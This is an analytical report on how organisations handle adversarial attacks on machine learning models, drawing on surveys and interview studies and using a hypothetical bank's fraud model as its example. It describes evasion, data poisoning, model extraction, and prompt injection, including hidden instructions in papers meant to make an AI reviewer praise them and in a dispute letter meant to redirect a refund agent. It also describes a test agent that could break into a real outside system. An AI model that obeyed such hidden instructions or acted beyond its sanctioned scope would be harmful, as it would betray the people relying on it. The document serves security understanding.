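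Many organisations haven't run even a limited test. *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (IANS, 2026) reports a survey of 113 CISOs by IANS, which sells research and advice to security leaders, and the recruitment firm Artico Search. About 71% of the CISOs' organisations had not yet done adversarial testing on their AI systems, and 37% said it wasn't currently a priority, though 66% had a dedicated AI policy. *CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes* (Lagonsin, 2026) dates the survey to April and May 2026 but credits the testing figure to an earlier study by the same two firms.

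Even if IANS had chosen its 113 respondents at random, the 71% could be off by about eight percentage points, which wouldn't change the conclusion that most of these organisations hadn't tested. CISOs also rated their current AI risk out of 10, and the average was 3.7 among those with mature AI security programmes and 7.8 among those with immature ones. These ratings may reflect real differences in protection, but a CISO whose organisation has never attacked its own models has little evidence to base a rating on.

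### What real attackers do

Apruzzese and colleagues investigated how often attackers use the methods described in research papers. They began with the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held over 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. In 2020 the research firm Gartner had predicted that 30% of cyberattacks by 2022 would involve poisoned training data, model theft or inputs designed to fool a model, but nothing in the database suggested a figure near that.

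The researchers then examined the records of a commercial phishing detector, which used several image classifiers to compare web pages with the sites they might be imitating. In July 2022 it processed hundreds of thousands of pages. For the 40 most frequently imitated web domains, it marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and sent them to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through 4,600 of these pages to find 100 that looked like deliberate attempts to fool the classifiers.

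The attackers' methods were simple. They blurred the company's logo on 23 of the 100 pages, cropped images on 20 and left out the company's name on 16. Some pages combined several methods. Criminals have used such methods for decades to stop software from reading text in images, and none of them requires computing a model's gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues couldn't rule out that some attackers had computed gradients, because they couldn't tell from a finished page how the attacker had designed it.

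More seriously, the sample contains only pages that the detector was uncertain about, so it omits any malicious page that the detector confidently classified as safe. Those would be the most successful attacks, and perhaps the most sophisticated.

This paper is evidence for worrying about simple attacks on models, although security professionals sometimes cite it as a reason not to worry about attacks. The people who blurred those logos had some success evading a machine learning model without calculating anything. A thief who splits a $900 purchase into three doesn't calculate anything either, and the bank still loses $900.

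### What practitioners report

In a 2022 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes.

| What the person described | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| A data breach, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
| Another ordinary attack, such as theft of computing power | 4 |
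| Too little to classify | 9 |

One of the evasion cases involved job applicants who spammed a recruitment system to learn what it rewarded. The other two were errors in self-driving vehicles that may have been accidental. In one of the poisoning cases, workers who labelled training data feared that automation would replace them, so they stalled or sabotaged the labelling. A firewall would not have stopped them, because the company had hired them to do that work.

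Among respondents, 3.6% described an attack on a model, or 2.2% if the two doubtful cases are left out. Counting all nine unclear replies as attacks would raise the 2.2% to about 9%. The question covered everything respondents had ever experienced, so these aren't yearly rates, and the bank can't simply use 3.6% in its loss calculation as the chance of an attack next year.

Respondents who dismissed the threat of poisoning or evasion most often said that outsiders had no access (14 replies for poisoning and 11 for evasion). In a 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues checked how common such access was among 271 practitioners.

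At 34.6% of the respondents' organisations, outsiders could send inputs to the model without seeing inside it, which is enough for many evasion attacks. Only 6.6% let outsiders reach the training data directly, and only 4.1% let them both inspect the model and send it inputs. Most of the poisoning papers that the researchers compared with practice had the attacker altering 10% to 30% of the training data. That situation is rarer among respondents, who typically took either a large share of their data from public sources or none.

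These figures show where an attack is possible but don't measure how often attacks happen. They also depend on respondents knowing every way into their own systems. Grosse and colleagues asked people to rate how likely they were to notice an attack, on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers were spread evenly around 50, and the researchers judged them too uninformative to use.

### Is it reasonable to neglect these attacks?

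The case for neglecting attacks that fool models is partly economic. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in 2022 that the expensive part is building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving an obvious signature, not calculating how to fool a model. Since many attacks that are more common already get past detection, Berlin saw no reason to prioritize these.

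Real systems can also make it hard for attackers to learn from their mistakes. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook's spam detection checked for automated activity, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual behaviour, and finally used models to analyse the post's content. A spammer whose post disappeared couldn't tell which check had caught it. Many experiments in research papers leave out the earlier checks.

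The usual reply is that organisations can't count attacks they don't look for. If they noticed a fifth of attacks on models, recognised a quarter of those as attacks, and publicly reported a fifth of the ones they recognised, each public report would represent 100 attacks. These fractions are invented, but there is evidence of gaps in monitoring. Only 31% of the CISOs in the IANS survey said their organisations logged and monitored the prompts people sent to AI tools.

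This reply could support any number of hidden attacks if the invented fractions were changed. Its strength depends on whether an attack leaves a trace somewhere else. Fraud does, because the stolen money appears in the bank's accounts even if the bank never recognises the evasion attack. The bank misses $1 million of fraud a year in total, so its losses from unrecognised evasion attacks can't exceed that.

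The bank could also have an investigator examine 300 of those missed frauds, chosen at random, for signs of probing, such as a series of refusals followed by smaller purchases. If none showed any, the bank could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its missed frauds involved recognisable probing. At the average value per fraud, those would total under $10,000 a year. If the investigator found 60 cases, the estimated total would be about $200,000 a year.

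Model extraction and membership inference do no visible damage. After a merchant copies a fraud-detection model, for example, the original works exactly as before, and nothing is missing from any account. Only a record of the queries could reveal the theft, so the lack of reports is very weak evidence that these attacks are rare.

The economic argument also predates the tools attackers now have. Ma and colleagues' attacker needed no access to the model's internals, only paid access to a leading language model and a place to post text that an agent might read. Their program automated some of the work that Berlin had considered expensive. This weakens any estimate based on what attacks cost in 2022, though it doesn't prove that criminals have adopted the method.

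A bank can therefore reasonably neglect the security of some models but not others. A model that forecasts cash-machine demand from the bank's own records, with no outside users, probably needs little attention. But anyone with a stolen card can try to fool the fraud model, and an attacker who succeeds makes money.

### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

Recent surveys report far more AI security problems than the earlier ones. Business Today's *AI Governance Gap* (2026) reports that nearly one in three organisations had a major AI-related security incident in the past year. *Many companies deploying AI often end up with much bigger security issues* (Hale, 2026) reports an AI security "incident or vulnerability" at four in five.

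Neither figure measures how often attackers target models. A vulnerability may never have been exploited, and an "AI-related" incident could be an employee pasting customer records into a chatbot. These figures may differ from the 3.6% in the 2022 survey more because of definitions than because of any rise in attacks. Markovic (2026), in *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list*, reports that 3,934 business and technology leaders told the consultancy PwC that attacks on AI systems were the cyber threat their companies felt least ready for. Their answers measure confidence rather than the frequency of attacks.

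Prompt injection has been used outside the laboratory. Kurakin and colleagues mention media reports of researchers who hid instructions in their papers so that a language model reviewing the work would praise it. The job applicant's hidden sentence relies on the same method, which takes no technical skill.

An AI agent can also cause harm when nobody has attacked it. Suppose the bank asks an agent to break into a copy of its payment system as a test, and tells it that every system it can reach is part of the simulation. If someone has connected the test network to the internet by mistake, the agent could break into another company's real system while following its instructions.

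If an agent damages real systems during a test because the testers failed to isolate the exercise, the testers have caused the harm. Counting the case as an attack on a model would exaggerate how often criminals use evasion, poisoning or prompt injection. Leaving it out of a risk assessment would be just as misleading, because an agent that can act on real systems can do damage without an attacker.

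The bank would need to make the same distinction if it let an agent issue refunds. Suppose the agent has wrongly paid out $5,000. A customer may have hidden an instruction in a dispute letter, an intruder may have stolen the agent's password, or the agent may have misjudged an ordinary request. Each cause has its own likelihood and remedy, even though the loss is the same. A filter for hostile text would help only with the hidden instruction, and a stronger password only with the intruder. A $500 daily limit on the agent's refunds would have reduced the loss in all three cases, unless the agent had made the payments over ten days or more without anyone noticing.

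## Why do data science and security teams leave a model's security to each other?

Noticing an attack on a bank's fraud model takes both data scientists, who know which payments the model misclassifies, and security staff, who know how attackers behave. Researchers who have asked both groups about such attacks have mostly found that neither was looking for them.

### Whom the researchers asked

Most of the evidence comes from five studies. Kumar and colleagues, Bieringer and colleagues, and Mink and colleagues interviewed practitioners. *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) reports an online survey. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of professionals, followed by two practical exercises for students.

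| Study | Who took part | Did it seek out security staff? | A main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues (2020) | A developer and a security person at each of 28 organisations | Yes | 22 of the 25 organisations that answered did not secure their models |
| Bieringer and colleagues (2021) | 15 people at European companies with under 200 employees | No | 4 of 15 passed responsibility for attacks on models to someone else |
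| Boenisch and colleagues (2021) | 83 machine learning practitioners | No | 24% had heard of none of four common attacks |
| Mink and colleagues (2023) | 21 data scientists and engineers | No | 20 of 21 had put no defence in place |
| Kakkad and colleagues (2026) | 12 professionals and 15 students | Yes | People with a security background were more concerned |

The third column shows that most of what researchers know about the gap between the two teams comes from the data science side, which is a weakness in this evidence.

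In their introduction, Kumar and colleagues report as their main result that 25 of the 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their models. In their findings, they report 22 of 25, leaving out three government bodies that gave no satisfactory answer. Only three organisations said they did secure their models. The figure of 25 in the introduction seems to come from subtracting those three from 28, which counts the three non-answers as organisations without tools.

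The difference hardly matters, since the share is 88% by one count and 89% by the other. Even if all three government bodies had secured their models, the share would still be 79%. More seriously, the paper treats whether organisations secure their models and whether they have the right tools as one question, though an organisation could be trying hard with poor tools. The sample had no start-ups, and 22 of the 28 organisations worked in fields such as finance, healthcare and cybersecurity, where staff should be more alert to attacks than most.

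Later papers report different numbers of participants for the study by Boenisch and colleagues. Between July and October 2020, 1,471 people followed the survey link and 94 completed the survey. Removing the students left 83, the number Grosse and colleagues give. Kakkad and colleagues describe the study as interviews with 72 participants. That doesn't match the survey or the earlier pilot, in which 41 practitioners and 32 students filled in a questionnaire.

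The invitation said the survey was about security and privacy, so it probably attracted people who already cared about them. Among practitioners in general, the share who had heard of none of the attacks may have been higher than 24%.

Mink and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving security out of their advertisement. They recruited on Upwork, a freelancing site, and paid $89 for a 90-minute interview. Nearly half of the participants didn't know that attacks on models were a field of study. Freelancers may have less contact with a company's security team than permanent staff do, so the study could overstate how isolated data scientists are.

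Bieringer and colleagues wanted to include two multinationals, but both refused after internal risk assessments. Participants at smaller companies drew their machine learning systems on a digital whiteboard and marked where an attacker might strike. Nine of the 14 who described their education had doctorates, so a lack of general education can't explain what they missed.

### Training that leaves the subject out

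Data scientists can't keep up with everything published in their field, so they learn what their projects, employers and degrees require. Mink and colleagues found that those requirements almost never included attacks on models. Company security courses taught people not to write passwords on sticky notes. Three participants had come across such attacks at university, but none could describe a specific defence.

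The exception was a data scientist who worked on military intelligence and saw such attacks regularly. Even in that field, clients often didn't ask for protection, and the team had to persuade them that the threat was real.

Interest in model security doesn't seem to be enough to make people knowledgeable about it. In Boenisch and colleagues' survey, 65% of respondents called the security of their models important or very important, but they knew no more about attacks and defences than the rest. People with higher degrees didn't know more either. Those with more years of machine learning experience did tend to know more, but the correlation was moderate (0.36, where 1 is perfect). Only 30% of respondents had learned about the subject at university, while about two-thirds had taught themselves.

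Security training also tends to leave out attacks on machine learning. Only five of the 28 organisations in Kumar and colleagues' study had a working knowledge of attacks on models. Ten of the 15 students in Kakkad and colleagues' study specialised in information security, and nearly all had taken part in capture-the-flag contests, where players practise hacking on purpose-built systems. Nine of the 15 had learned about attacks on websites this way, and one had learned about attacks on machine learning.

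As a result, few people can talk to both teams. In Grosse and colleagues' 2022 survey, 82% of respondents said they knew about machine learning and 34.5% said they knew about security. Only 17.3% said they knew about machine learning, security, and attacks on models.

Kakkad and colleagues found that professionals who had studied or worked in security were more concerned about these attacks, while a machine learning background made no clear difference. The finding is plausible but rests on very little data. Ten of the 12 professionals had worked in machine learning, leaving only two to compare them with. The researchers also ran six tests for links between background and concern. A common correction for that many tests would lower the usual threshold for significance from 0.05 to about 0.008, and the two results for a security background, with p-values of 0.017 and 0.035, would not meet it.

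### Targets, deadlines and the price of a defence

Bieringer and colleagues asked participants what was on their company's checklist for machine learning. Of the 14 who answered, 13 listed performance and six listed security. An engineer told Mink and colleagues that projects were so tightly scheduled that nobody had time or energy for defences. Another participant estimated that a company would need three or four specialists, costing millions of dollars a year.

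Many defences also make a model less accurate. About two-thirds of the professionals in Kakkad and colleagues' survey thought security measures would affect accuracy more than anything else. One analyst in Mink and colleagues' study said that a bank doesn't want to lose money because of a less accurate model, so the security staff should adapt rather than the modellers.

The hypothetical bank's figures show why a data scientist might take that view. With $10 million of attempted fraud a year, each percentage point drop in the block rate costs the bank $100,000. The bank put its expected loss from an attack on the model, before any new controls, at about $50,000 a year. A defence that halved this loss would save $25,000, but lowering the everyday block rate by more than a quarter of a percentage point would cost more than that.

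The lower block rate is also easier to see than the saving. It appears in the data science team's next report, and the team may have to explain it, whereas the fraud that the defence prevented appears in no report. A data scientist whose target is the block rate therefore has a reason to reject even a defence that would save the bank money overall.

However, another of Mink and colleagues' participants thought customers would accept lower accuracy if an attack could make the whole project collapse. A data scientist needs an estimate of the risk to make that case, but nobody in the study was monitoring for the attacks that such an estimate would depend on.

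### Teams that never meet

A data scientist and manager in banking told Mink and colleagues that the company's security team was "relatively isolated" and that the two teams had never worked on a project together. Some participants' companies held lunches where staff presented their work to other teams, but an engineer told the researchers that nobody had ever given a talk about security at one. Only one of the 21 participants had colleagues who specialised in machine learning security.

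When the teams do talk, they may misunderstand each other. Bieringer and colleagues asked a participant about backdoors, meaning hidden triggers that an attacker trains into a model. The participant thought of a malicious software library, as most security staff would. At the bank, a data scientist might ask whether anyone had checked the fraud model for backdoors, and a security engineer who had scanned its libraries could honestly say yes.

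Data science work is sometimes split among several teams too. Several people told Mink and colleagues that they didn't know what the other teams working on the same system did. Data scientists couldn't say how colleagues had collected or cleaned the data, and an engineer who prepared data knew little about the models it was for. Six of the 15 participants in Bieringer and colleagues' study described systems that used machine learning in several ways or had several separate pipelines. In such a system, the output of one group's model may be the input to another's.

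Meetings alone might not solve the problem. At some of the smaller organisations in Kumar and colleagues' study, one person handled both development and security. If those organisations also left their models unprotected, poor communication between teams can't have been the reason.

### Duties that nobody assigned

Mink and colleagues asked participants who was responsible for protecting models. Four thought it was somebody else's job, and each named someone different: the security programmer, the web developers, the security or IT staff, and the owner of the company. Others said nobody was responsible. A participant in Bieringer and colleagues' study, who worked on human resources software, called it a "concern of the other teams".

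A few people took on the work without being asked. One engineer removed private information from a dataset because it seemed the right thing to do. An organisation can't rely on this, since volunteers may get little in return. Ren and colleagues cite research on AI ethics in companies, which found that similar duties often fell to volunteers, rarely helped their careers and went unnoticed by managers.

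The results of Boenisch and colleagues' survey were less bleak, as most respondents said that somebody looked after the security of their models, whether themselves, a group or a designated expert. But some, at companies of every size, said that nobody did. Several respondents named their IT department, and one said the job belonged to whoever deployed the model. The survey didn't ask the people they named whether they agreed that the job was theirs.

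Hardly any researchers have asked security staff the same question. The analysts in Kumar and colleagues' study tended to trust the makers of machine learning toolkits, and don't seem to have relied on their own data scientists. The evidence that data scientists leave security to security staff is therefore much stronger than the evidence that security staff leave it to data scientists.

Gupta and Dasgupta (2021), in *Who is Responsible for Adversarial Defense?*, listed six ways to attack a deployed model and proposed which professions should defend against each. Software developers would deal with altered inputs, operations engineers with sensors and other devices, and network and IT security staff with the communication channel and the server. Data scientists would protect the model's structure and share with network staff the job of stopping attackers who adapt.

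The division is sensible, though Gupta and Dasgupta propose it without testing it. It also shows how easily a duty can be left unassigned. They considered only attacks on models already in use, so they left out poisoning, and no profession on their list has to prevent it.

### How poisoned data gets past every team

When Kumar and colleagues asked organisations which attack would harm them most, ten chose poisoning, the most common answer. Mink and colleagues point out that responsibility for poisoning is hard to assign because the attack begins during data collection, the defence has to come then or during model development, and the damage appears only once the model is in use. A different team may be in charge at each stage.

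Suppose the criminal group that pays itself to poison the bank's training data does this for three months, using 40 new accounts. The fraud model blocks most of the payments, but each time the account holder confirms by text message that the payment was genuine, so the bank lets it through and labels it "genuine".

The security team looks for intruders and finds none, because customers have used their own accounts in permitted ways. The data engineers check that the records are complete, correctly formatted and free of duplicates, and the planted payments pass. The engineers may not know which patterns matter to the model, so they reasonably leave unusual ones to the data scientists.

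Data scientists at a bank, for example, might receive a file from inside the bank and assume that the engineers have checked it. Several participants in a study by Mink and colleagues treated data this way. One, who wasn't sure whether the data engineers did any security checks, described simply training on the data the client provided.

Testing, which should reveal the problem, hides it here. Suppose the test set contains 100,000 recent payments, including 200 real frauds and 300 of the group's payments. The old model and the retrained one each block 180 of the real frauds and 120 honest payments. The old model also blocks 250 of the group's payments, while the retrained model, now poisoned, blocks none.

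| | Old model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds blocked | 180 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Blocked payments with the label "genuine" | 370 | 120 |
| Precision | 33% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 99.61% | 99.86% |

The test counts the old model's 250 correct fraud flags as mistakes. The data scientists report that the new model catches as much fraud as the old one and bothers far fewer customers, and a manager approves it.

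Before the model goes into use, the security team scans the server, reviews the permissions and confirms that the file is the one the data scientists released. After that, the engineers who monitor the model see fewer blocked payments and fewer complaints. Some months later, the group makes the same kind of payment with stolen cards. The bank finds out when the cardholders dispute the payments. The fraud department records the payments as missed fraud and asks for the model to be retrained.

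Forty new accounts that mostly paid one another would have looked strange to anyone who examined them together. But the engineers checked records, the data scientists checked scores, and the security team checked for break-ins. Each team did its job properly and had some reason to think another had covered the rest.

Even if someone finds the planted payments, the security team may never hear about them. A respondent to Grosse and colleagues' 2022 survey described how a badly configured filter caused examples of one very common malware family to swamp a model's training data. This made the model worse and looked like poisoning. A data scientist at the bank might assume that the 300 payments were a similar accident and correct the labels without telling anyone.

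### Logs and flaws that security tools can't read

Giving the whole job to the security team wouldn't work either, at least with the tools Kumar and colleagues found in 2020. In ordinary systems, computers send records of important events to a central program, where analysts search them for signs of attack. Analysts also share detection rules in a common format, so one company's rule can protect many others. Machine learning environments offered no comparable view of what was happening, so Kumar and colleagues called them "illegible to security analysts".

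The fraud scores would be hard to interpret even if the bank sent all of them to the security team's central program. An analyst who sees 50 low scores for one merchant can't tell whether the merchant is honest or has learned how to get low scores from the model. A data scientist might be able to tell, but data scientists don't usually watch security alerts.

Security teams also rely on public lists of known flaws. When a researcher reports a flaw in ordinary software, it gets an identification number and a severity score out of 10. A company can then scan its computers for the flaw. Kumar and colleagues wrote that it wasn't clear how to score a flaw in a model, and that organisations had no way to scan for one.

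Proofpoint's email filter did get an entry in a public vulnerability list, with a severity score of 3.7. But that entry covers one supplier's product, and the bank's fraud model exists only at the bank. No public list will include the model, so a security team that works through such lists in order of severity won't get to it.

Responding to an attack on a model is difficult too. With ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays, analysts find the infected machines and disconnect them. But if the bank's security team disconnected the fraud model, payments would go through unchecked or stop, and the credit department would lose the scores it uses to set card limits. The security team needs the data scientists to tell it what else depends on the model and how badly a fooled model could behave. The data scientists may not know either. An engineer in Kumar and colleagues' study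 wanted somebody to say what the worst outcome of an attack could be.

### What each side says for itself

Data scientists say they lack time, authority and usable tools. Their complaints about time and authority are easy to believe, because they work to deadlines and anyone who delays a launch to test for attacks that no manager has mentioned takes a personal risk. Several participants told Mink and colleagues that they kept to the rules and tasks their company gave them.

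The complaint about tools is only partly fair, because free programs for attacking and defending models existed by 2020. None of Mink and colleagues' participants knew of any that they could use. Boenisch and colleagues asked about eight software libraries for security and privacy, and only one was familiar to about half of the respondents. But many such programs come from researchers and are hard to use in a working product. One engineer said reproducing the results of a research paper was never straightforward. Participants wanted defences built into the software and cloud services they already used.

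Security staff say that phishing and malware do more harm than attacks on models. All 28 organisations told Kumar and colleagues that the security of their AI mattered to the business, but only six, all large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to it.

People who build models partly agree with this order of priorities. Grosse and colleagues asked them about the most pressing security challenges before mentioning any attacks on models. The answers included 35 mentions of ordinary security problems and 21 of attacks on machine learning. The largest group, with 52 mentions, concerned data, and these were often too vague to classify.

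Gupta and Dasgupta offer another argument for the security side. They say protecting the server should come first because an intruder who controls it can change the model's answer directly and has little need for a carefully altered input. This is right about intruders, but a thief at a till or a customer with an odd pattern of payments never breaks into the server.

Security teams also have little attention to spare. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes analysts who already receive more alerts than they can handle, many of them false. A new stream of ambiguous alerts from a fraud model could cause them to miss a real intrusion. The bank might well decide that its analysts should spend most of their time on phishing rather than the fraud model, but somebody has to make that decision, and it seems that nobody had in many of the organisations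 in these studies.

### What the newer studies confirm and change

Kakkad and colleagues recruited some of the professionals for their 2026 comparative study at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity, about when Mink and colleagues published their results. The study supports the earlier findings about training and accuracy, but it can't show what has changed since then.

*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) states that the security of machine learning systems still depends largely on what individual practitioners know, and that universities teach them little about it. It relies on earlier studies, including the one by Boenisch and colleagues, so it isn't independent evidence that the problem has lasted. In the 2026 survey, about 71% of CISOs said their organisations hadn't tested their AI systems against attack. That is better evidence that the work still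 isn't being done, though it doesn't explain why.

Security staff seem to have become more aware that models can be attacked. Between January 2025 and April 2026, Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 security operations centre staff at 17 organisations. These centres watch for attacks and respond to them. The researchers prepared questions about five risks of language models and deliberately left out prompt injection and data poisoning. Participants kept raising both anyway, unlike the analyst in Kumar and colleagues' 2020 study who considered attacks on models futuristic.

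The two groups aren't strictly comparable. Thurner and colleagues accepted only people with experience of language models, and asked about tools that security teams use themselves. An analyst who worries about prompt injection in a security assistant may never have thought about a fraud model that the data science team runs. None of the newer studies interviewed both a developer and a security person at the same organisation, as Kumar and colleagues did.

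The broadest recent evidence is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Responsible AI covers fairness, transparency, privacy and safety as well as security. In studies up to 2022, many developers didn't think these subjects were relevant to their work. More recent studies describe wider awareness, specialist jobs and regular procedures. In one of them, 26 practitioners followed up in 2023, three years after their first interviews, felt that companies had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

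Most of the progress that Deng and colleagues describe in detail concerns fairness, explanations and documentation, and security may have lagged behind. They also found that training and support from employers hadn't kept up with awareness. Good documentation of how a model performs now counts towards some practitioners' performance targets, which gives them a reason to do work that people in earlier studies did unasked or not at all. But other studies in the review report that it is unclear who owns the documents, and that practitioners struggle to keep them up to date when models change quickly.

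## Who is accountable for AI security in organisations today?

In research interviews before 2025, many practitioners couldn't say who was responsible for their models' security. Since mid-2025, at least five surveys of security and technology leaders have included a version of this question. The share of organisations that give the job to the CISO or the security team ranges from 7% to 53%, depending on the survey and company size. The results vary less for organisations with no single accountable person, which seem to make up between a tenth and a quarter of the total.

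### The CISO's share falls as companies grow

AI governance means deciding which AI an organisation may use, for what purposes and under what rules. In October 2026, IANS and Artico Search published answers from 514 chief information security officers (CISOs) on which executive was primarily accountable for it. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) breaks the answers down by company revenue. Below $1 billion, the most common answer was the CISO, named by 26%, followed by the chief information officer (CIO), who runs IT, at 20%. Between $1 billion and $10 billion, the most common answer was the CIO at 38%, while 11% named the CISO. At $10 billion or more, the most common answer was a chief AI officer or head of AI at 22%, while 18% named the CIO and 7% the CISO.

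Only 73 of the CISOs worked at the largest companies, so the 22% and 18% represent about 16 and 13 people. Another sample could easily reverse their order. The fall in the CISO's share is more certain. If the respondents were a random sample, the 19-point gap between the smallest and largest companies would be accurate to within about eight points.

Between 15% and 19% of the CISOs, depending on company size, said that no single executive was accountable. *Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations* (Coker, 2026) gives the range as 14% to 19%, a difference too small to matter. This figure hardly varies with company size, unlike the share who said the CISO was accountable. Large companies give the job to different people than smaller companies do, but they don't seem much more likely to have made a single executive accountable.

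An accountable executive may also have no specialist committee to answer to. Only 21% of the largest companies and 9% of the others had a fully working board committee on AI ethics or responsible AI. Between 43% and 48% had no plans for one.

### The head of AI security

The same survey found that 65% of the largest companies had a head of AI security, meaning a security leader responsible for AI risk. Only 18%, or about 13 companies, had made this a separate post. The other 47% had added it to another leader's job. With so few respondents, the 65% could be off by about 11 points in either direction.

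Coker reports that 9% of medium-sized companies and 6% of small ones have the role, but these figures appear to count only separate posts. According to Hinton, another 38% of small companies combine the role with a different job. The figure of 65% for the largest companies should therefore be compared with 44% for small ones. Comparing it with 6% makes the largest companies look more than ten times as likely to have the role.

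IANS and Artico describe the role as one of the fastest to emerge, but they first asked their AI questions in 2026, so they have no earlier figure to show how quickly it has spread. Nick Kakolowski, a research director at IANS, told Hinton that it was the new role respondents mentioned most often. That suggests security leaders are interested in the role, but it doesn't measure how fast companies are creating it. Artico also earns money by finding security executives, so it benefits if companies believe they need a new one.

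Having a head of AI security doesn't settle who is accountable for AI. CISOs at the largest companies reported that 65% of these companies have the role, but that the CISO is in charge of AI governance at only 7%. So at most of these companies, someone outside the security team probably sets the rules that a head of AI security has to work with.

### Five surveys and their sponsors

The other four surveys asked about AI security instead of AI governance. Most had a sponsor with something to sell.

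Google paid for the survey behind the Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025) and helped write the questions. The Alliance is a non-profit, but Google sells AI models, cloud computing and security products. Check Point's *2026 Cloud Security Report* (2026), which the research firm Cybersecurity Insiders produced, recommends that organisations manage AI security through a unified architecture and ends with a page of Check Point products that would supply it.

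The fourth survey came from Acuvity, an AI security company (Sutherland, 2025, *A Lack of AI Governance Leads to Additional Security Risks*). Proofpoint now publishes it as *The State of AI Security 2025* (2025). Satyam Sinha, Acuvity's co-founder, who has since moved to Proofpoint, said in Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *State of AI Security Report* that the results would help leaders to "prioritize AI governance and runtime security now". Runtime security protects AI while it is in use.

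The security specialists Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu ran the fifth survey, which Zeltser (2026) summarises in *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*. They have a milder interest in the results. They published the report on the website of the AI Defense Matrix, a framework for planning AI defences, and Zeltser advises readers to use the framework and its product catalogue.

In the table, quotation marks show a survey's exact wording.

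| Survey and sponsor | Who answered | What it asked | Main answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IANS and Artico Search, as Hinton reports | 514 CISOs, 2026 | Which executive is primarily accountable for AI governance | CISO 26%, 11% and 7%, from the smallest to the largest companies; no single executive 15–19% |
| AI Security Decisions Report, by Zeltser and Yu | Over 300 security professionals, 2026 | Who is primarily accountable for AI security decisions | CISO or central security leadership, under half; shared with no primary owner, one in eight; not yet established, one in eight |
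| Cloud Security Alliance, paid for by Google | 300 IT and security professionals, summer 2025 | Who leads the protection of AI | Security team 53% |
| Check Point | 1,042 cybersecurity and IT professionals, early 2026 | "Who holds the primary accountability for AI Security risks and policy enforcement" | CISO or security 44%, cross-functional committee 40%, CIO or IT leadership 36% |
| Acuvity, now Proofpoint | Over 275 US security and technology leaders, August–September 2025 | "Who has primary responsibility for AI security in your organization?" (one answer only) | CIO or IT 29%, chief data officer 17.4%, infrastructure team 15%, CISO 14.5%, chief technology officer 12.3%, shared 10.1% |

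### Why the answers conflict

Acuvity (14.5%) and the Cloud Security Alliance (53%) asked different people different questions, and a single organisation could truthfully give a different answer to each. The gap between the two figures is too wide to be due to chance, because random error with about 300 respondents is rarely more than six percentage points.

Suppose a bank's chief AI officer decides which AI tools staff may use, and its security team protects those tools. The CISO leads that team and reports to the CIO, and a committee of senior managers approves new systems. The bank could give a different answer to each survey. It would name the chief AI officer if IANS asked about AI governance, but tell the Cloud Security Alliance that the security team leads. Its answer to Acuvity might be the CISO or the CIO, depending on who filled in the form. A respondent to Check Point's survey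 could select the CISO, the CIO and the committee.

Check Point asked who holds "the primary accountability", but the survey evidently accepted several answers, since the shares for its six options add up to 164%. The 44% for the CISO therefore can't show how often the CISO is accountable alone. The published figures are consistent with that being true at anywhere from none to 44% of organisations.

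Acuvity's survey question allowed one answer, and the shares add up to 98%, which would make sense if a few people weren't sure. But the labels in Acuvity's report aren't always reliable. A question about likely incidents is also labelled "select one only", yet its answers add up to 301%.

The survey questions also don't separate doing the work from being accountable for it. The Alliance asked who leads the protection of AI and Acuvity asked who has responsibility, so respondents to either survey may have named the team that does the work. *CISOs are feeling the security burden of accelerated AI use* (Kitson, 2026) describes a Proofpoint survey of 1,600 CISOs in 16 countries, in which eight in ten said they were expected to manage AI security risks without a matching increase in resources or expertise. These CISOs are responsible for the work, but that doesn't establish whether they can refuse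 a risky system or pay to make it safer. Patrick Joyce, a CISO at Proofpoint, said that CISOs "can't own the risk alone". Proofpoint sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in CISOs getting larger budgets.

The choice of respondents probably affects the results too. Security and IT staff answered the three surveys in which the security side scores highest. Acuvity's sample included CIOs and chief data officers, who may be more likely to name their own departments. Answers can also depend on a person's position. In a 2026 survey by SANS, which trains security professionals, half of the leaders reported a formal programme for managing AI risk, compared with 36% of the practitioners. The practitioners may not have known about programmes that existed mainly on paper, or the two groups may have understood "formal" differently.

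But security people don't always say that they are accountable. All 514 respondents to the AI questions from IANS and Artico were CISOs, and about 18% said that the CISO was accountable. The figure is most likely low because the question was about governance. Acuvity asked about security and got an equally low figure, which seems better explained by its mix of respondents. Confirming these explanations would require asking the same people both questions.

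Estimates of how many organisations lack a single accountable person are closer together. Acuvity found that 10.1% had shared responsibility, while IANS and Artico found that up to 19% had no single accountable executive. In Zeltser and Yu's survey, a quarter of the sample either shared accountability or had not established it. This figure may be higher partly because two of the survey's answers fit this category.

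### Accountable for which risks?

An organisation can have someone accountable for AI security who has never thought about its fraud model. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 52% of respondents named data exposure as their top security concern, while 12% named tampering with a model and 10% named data poisoning. The bank would count towards the 53% of organisations whose security teams lead the protection of AI even if its team were mainly trying to stop investigators from pasting customers' letters into chatbots.

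The same survey, reported in Help Net Security's *Governance maturity defines enterprise AI confidence*, found that responsibility for securing AI falls mostly to the security team, while responsibility for deploying it is spread across dedicated AI teams, IT departments and mixed groups.

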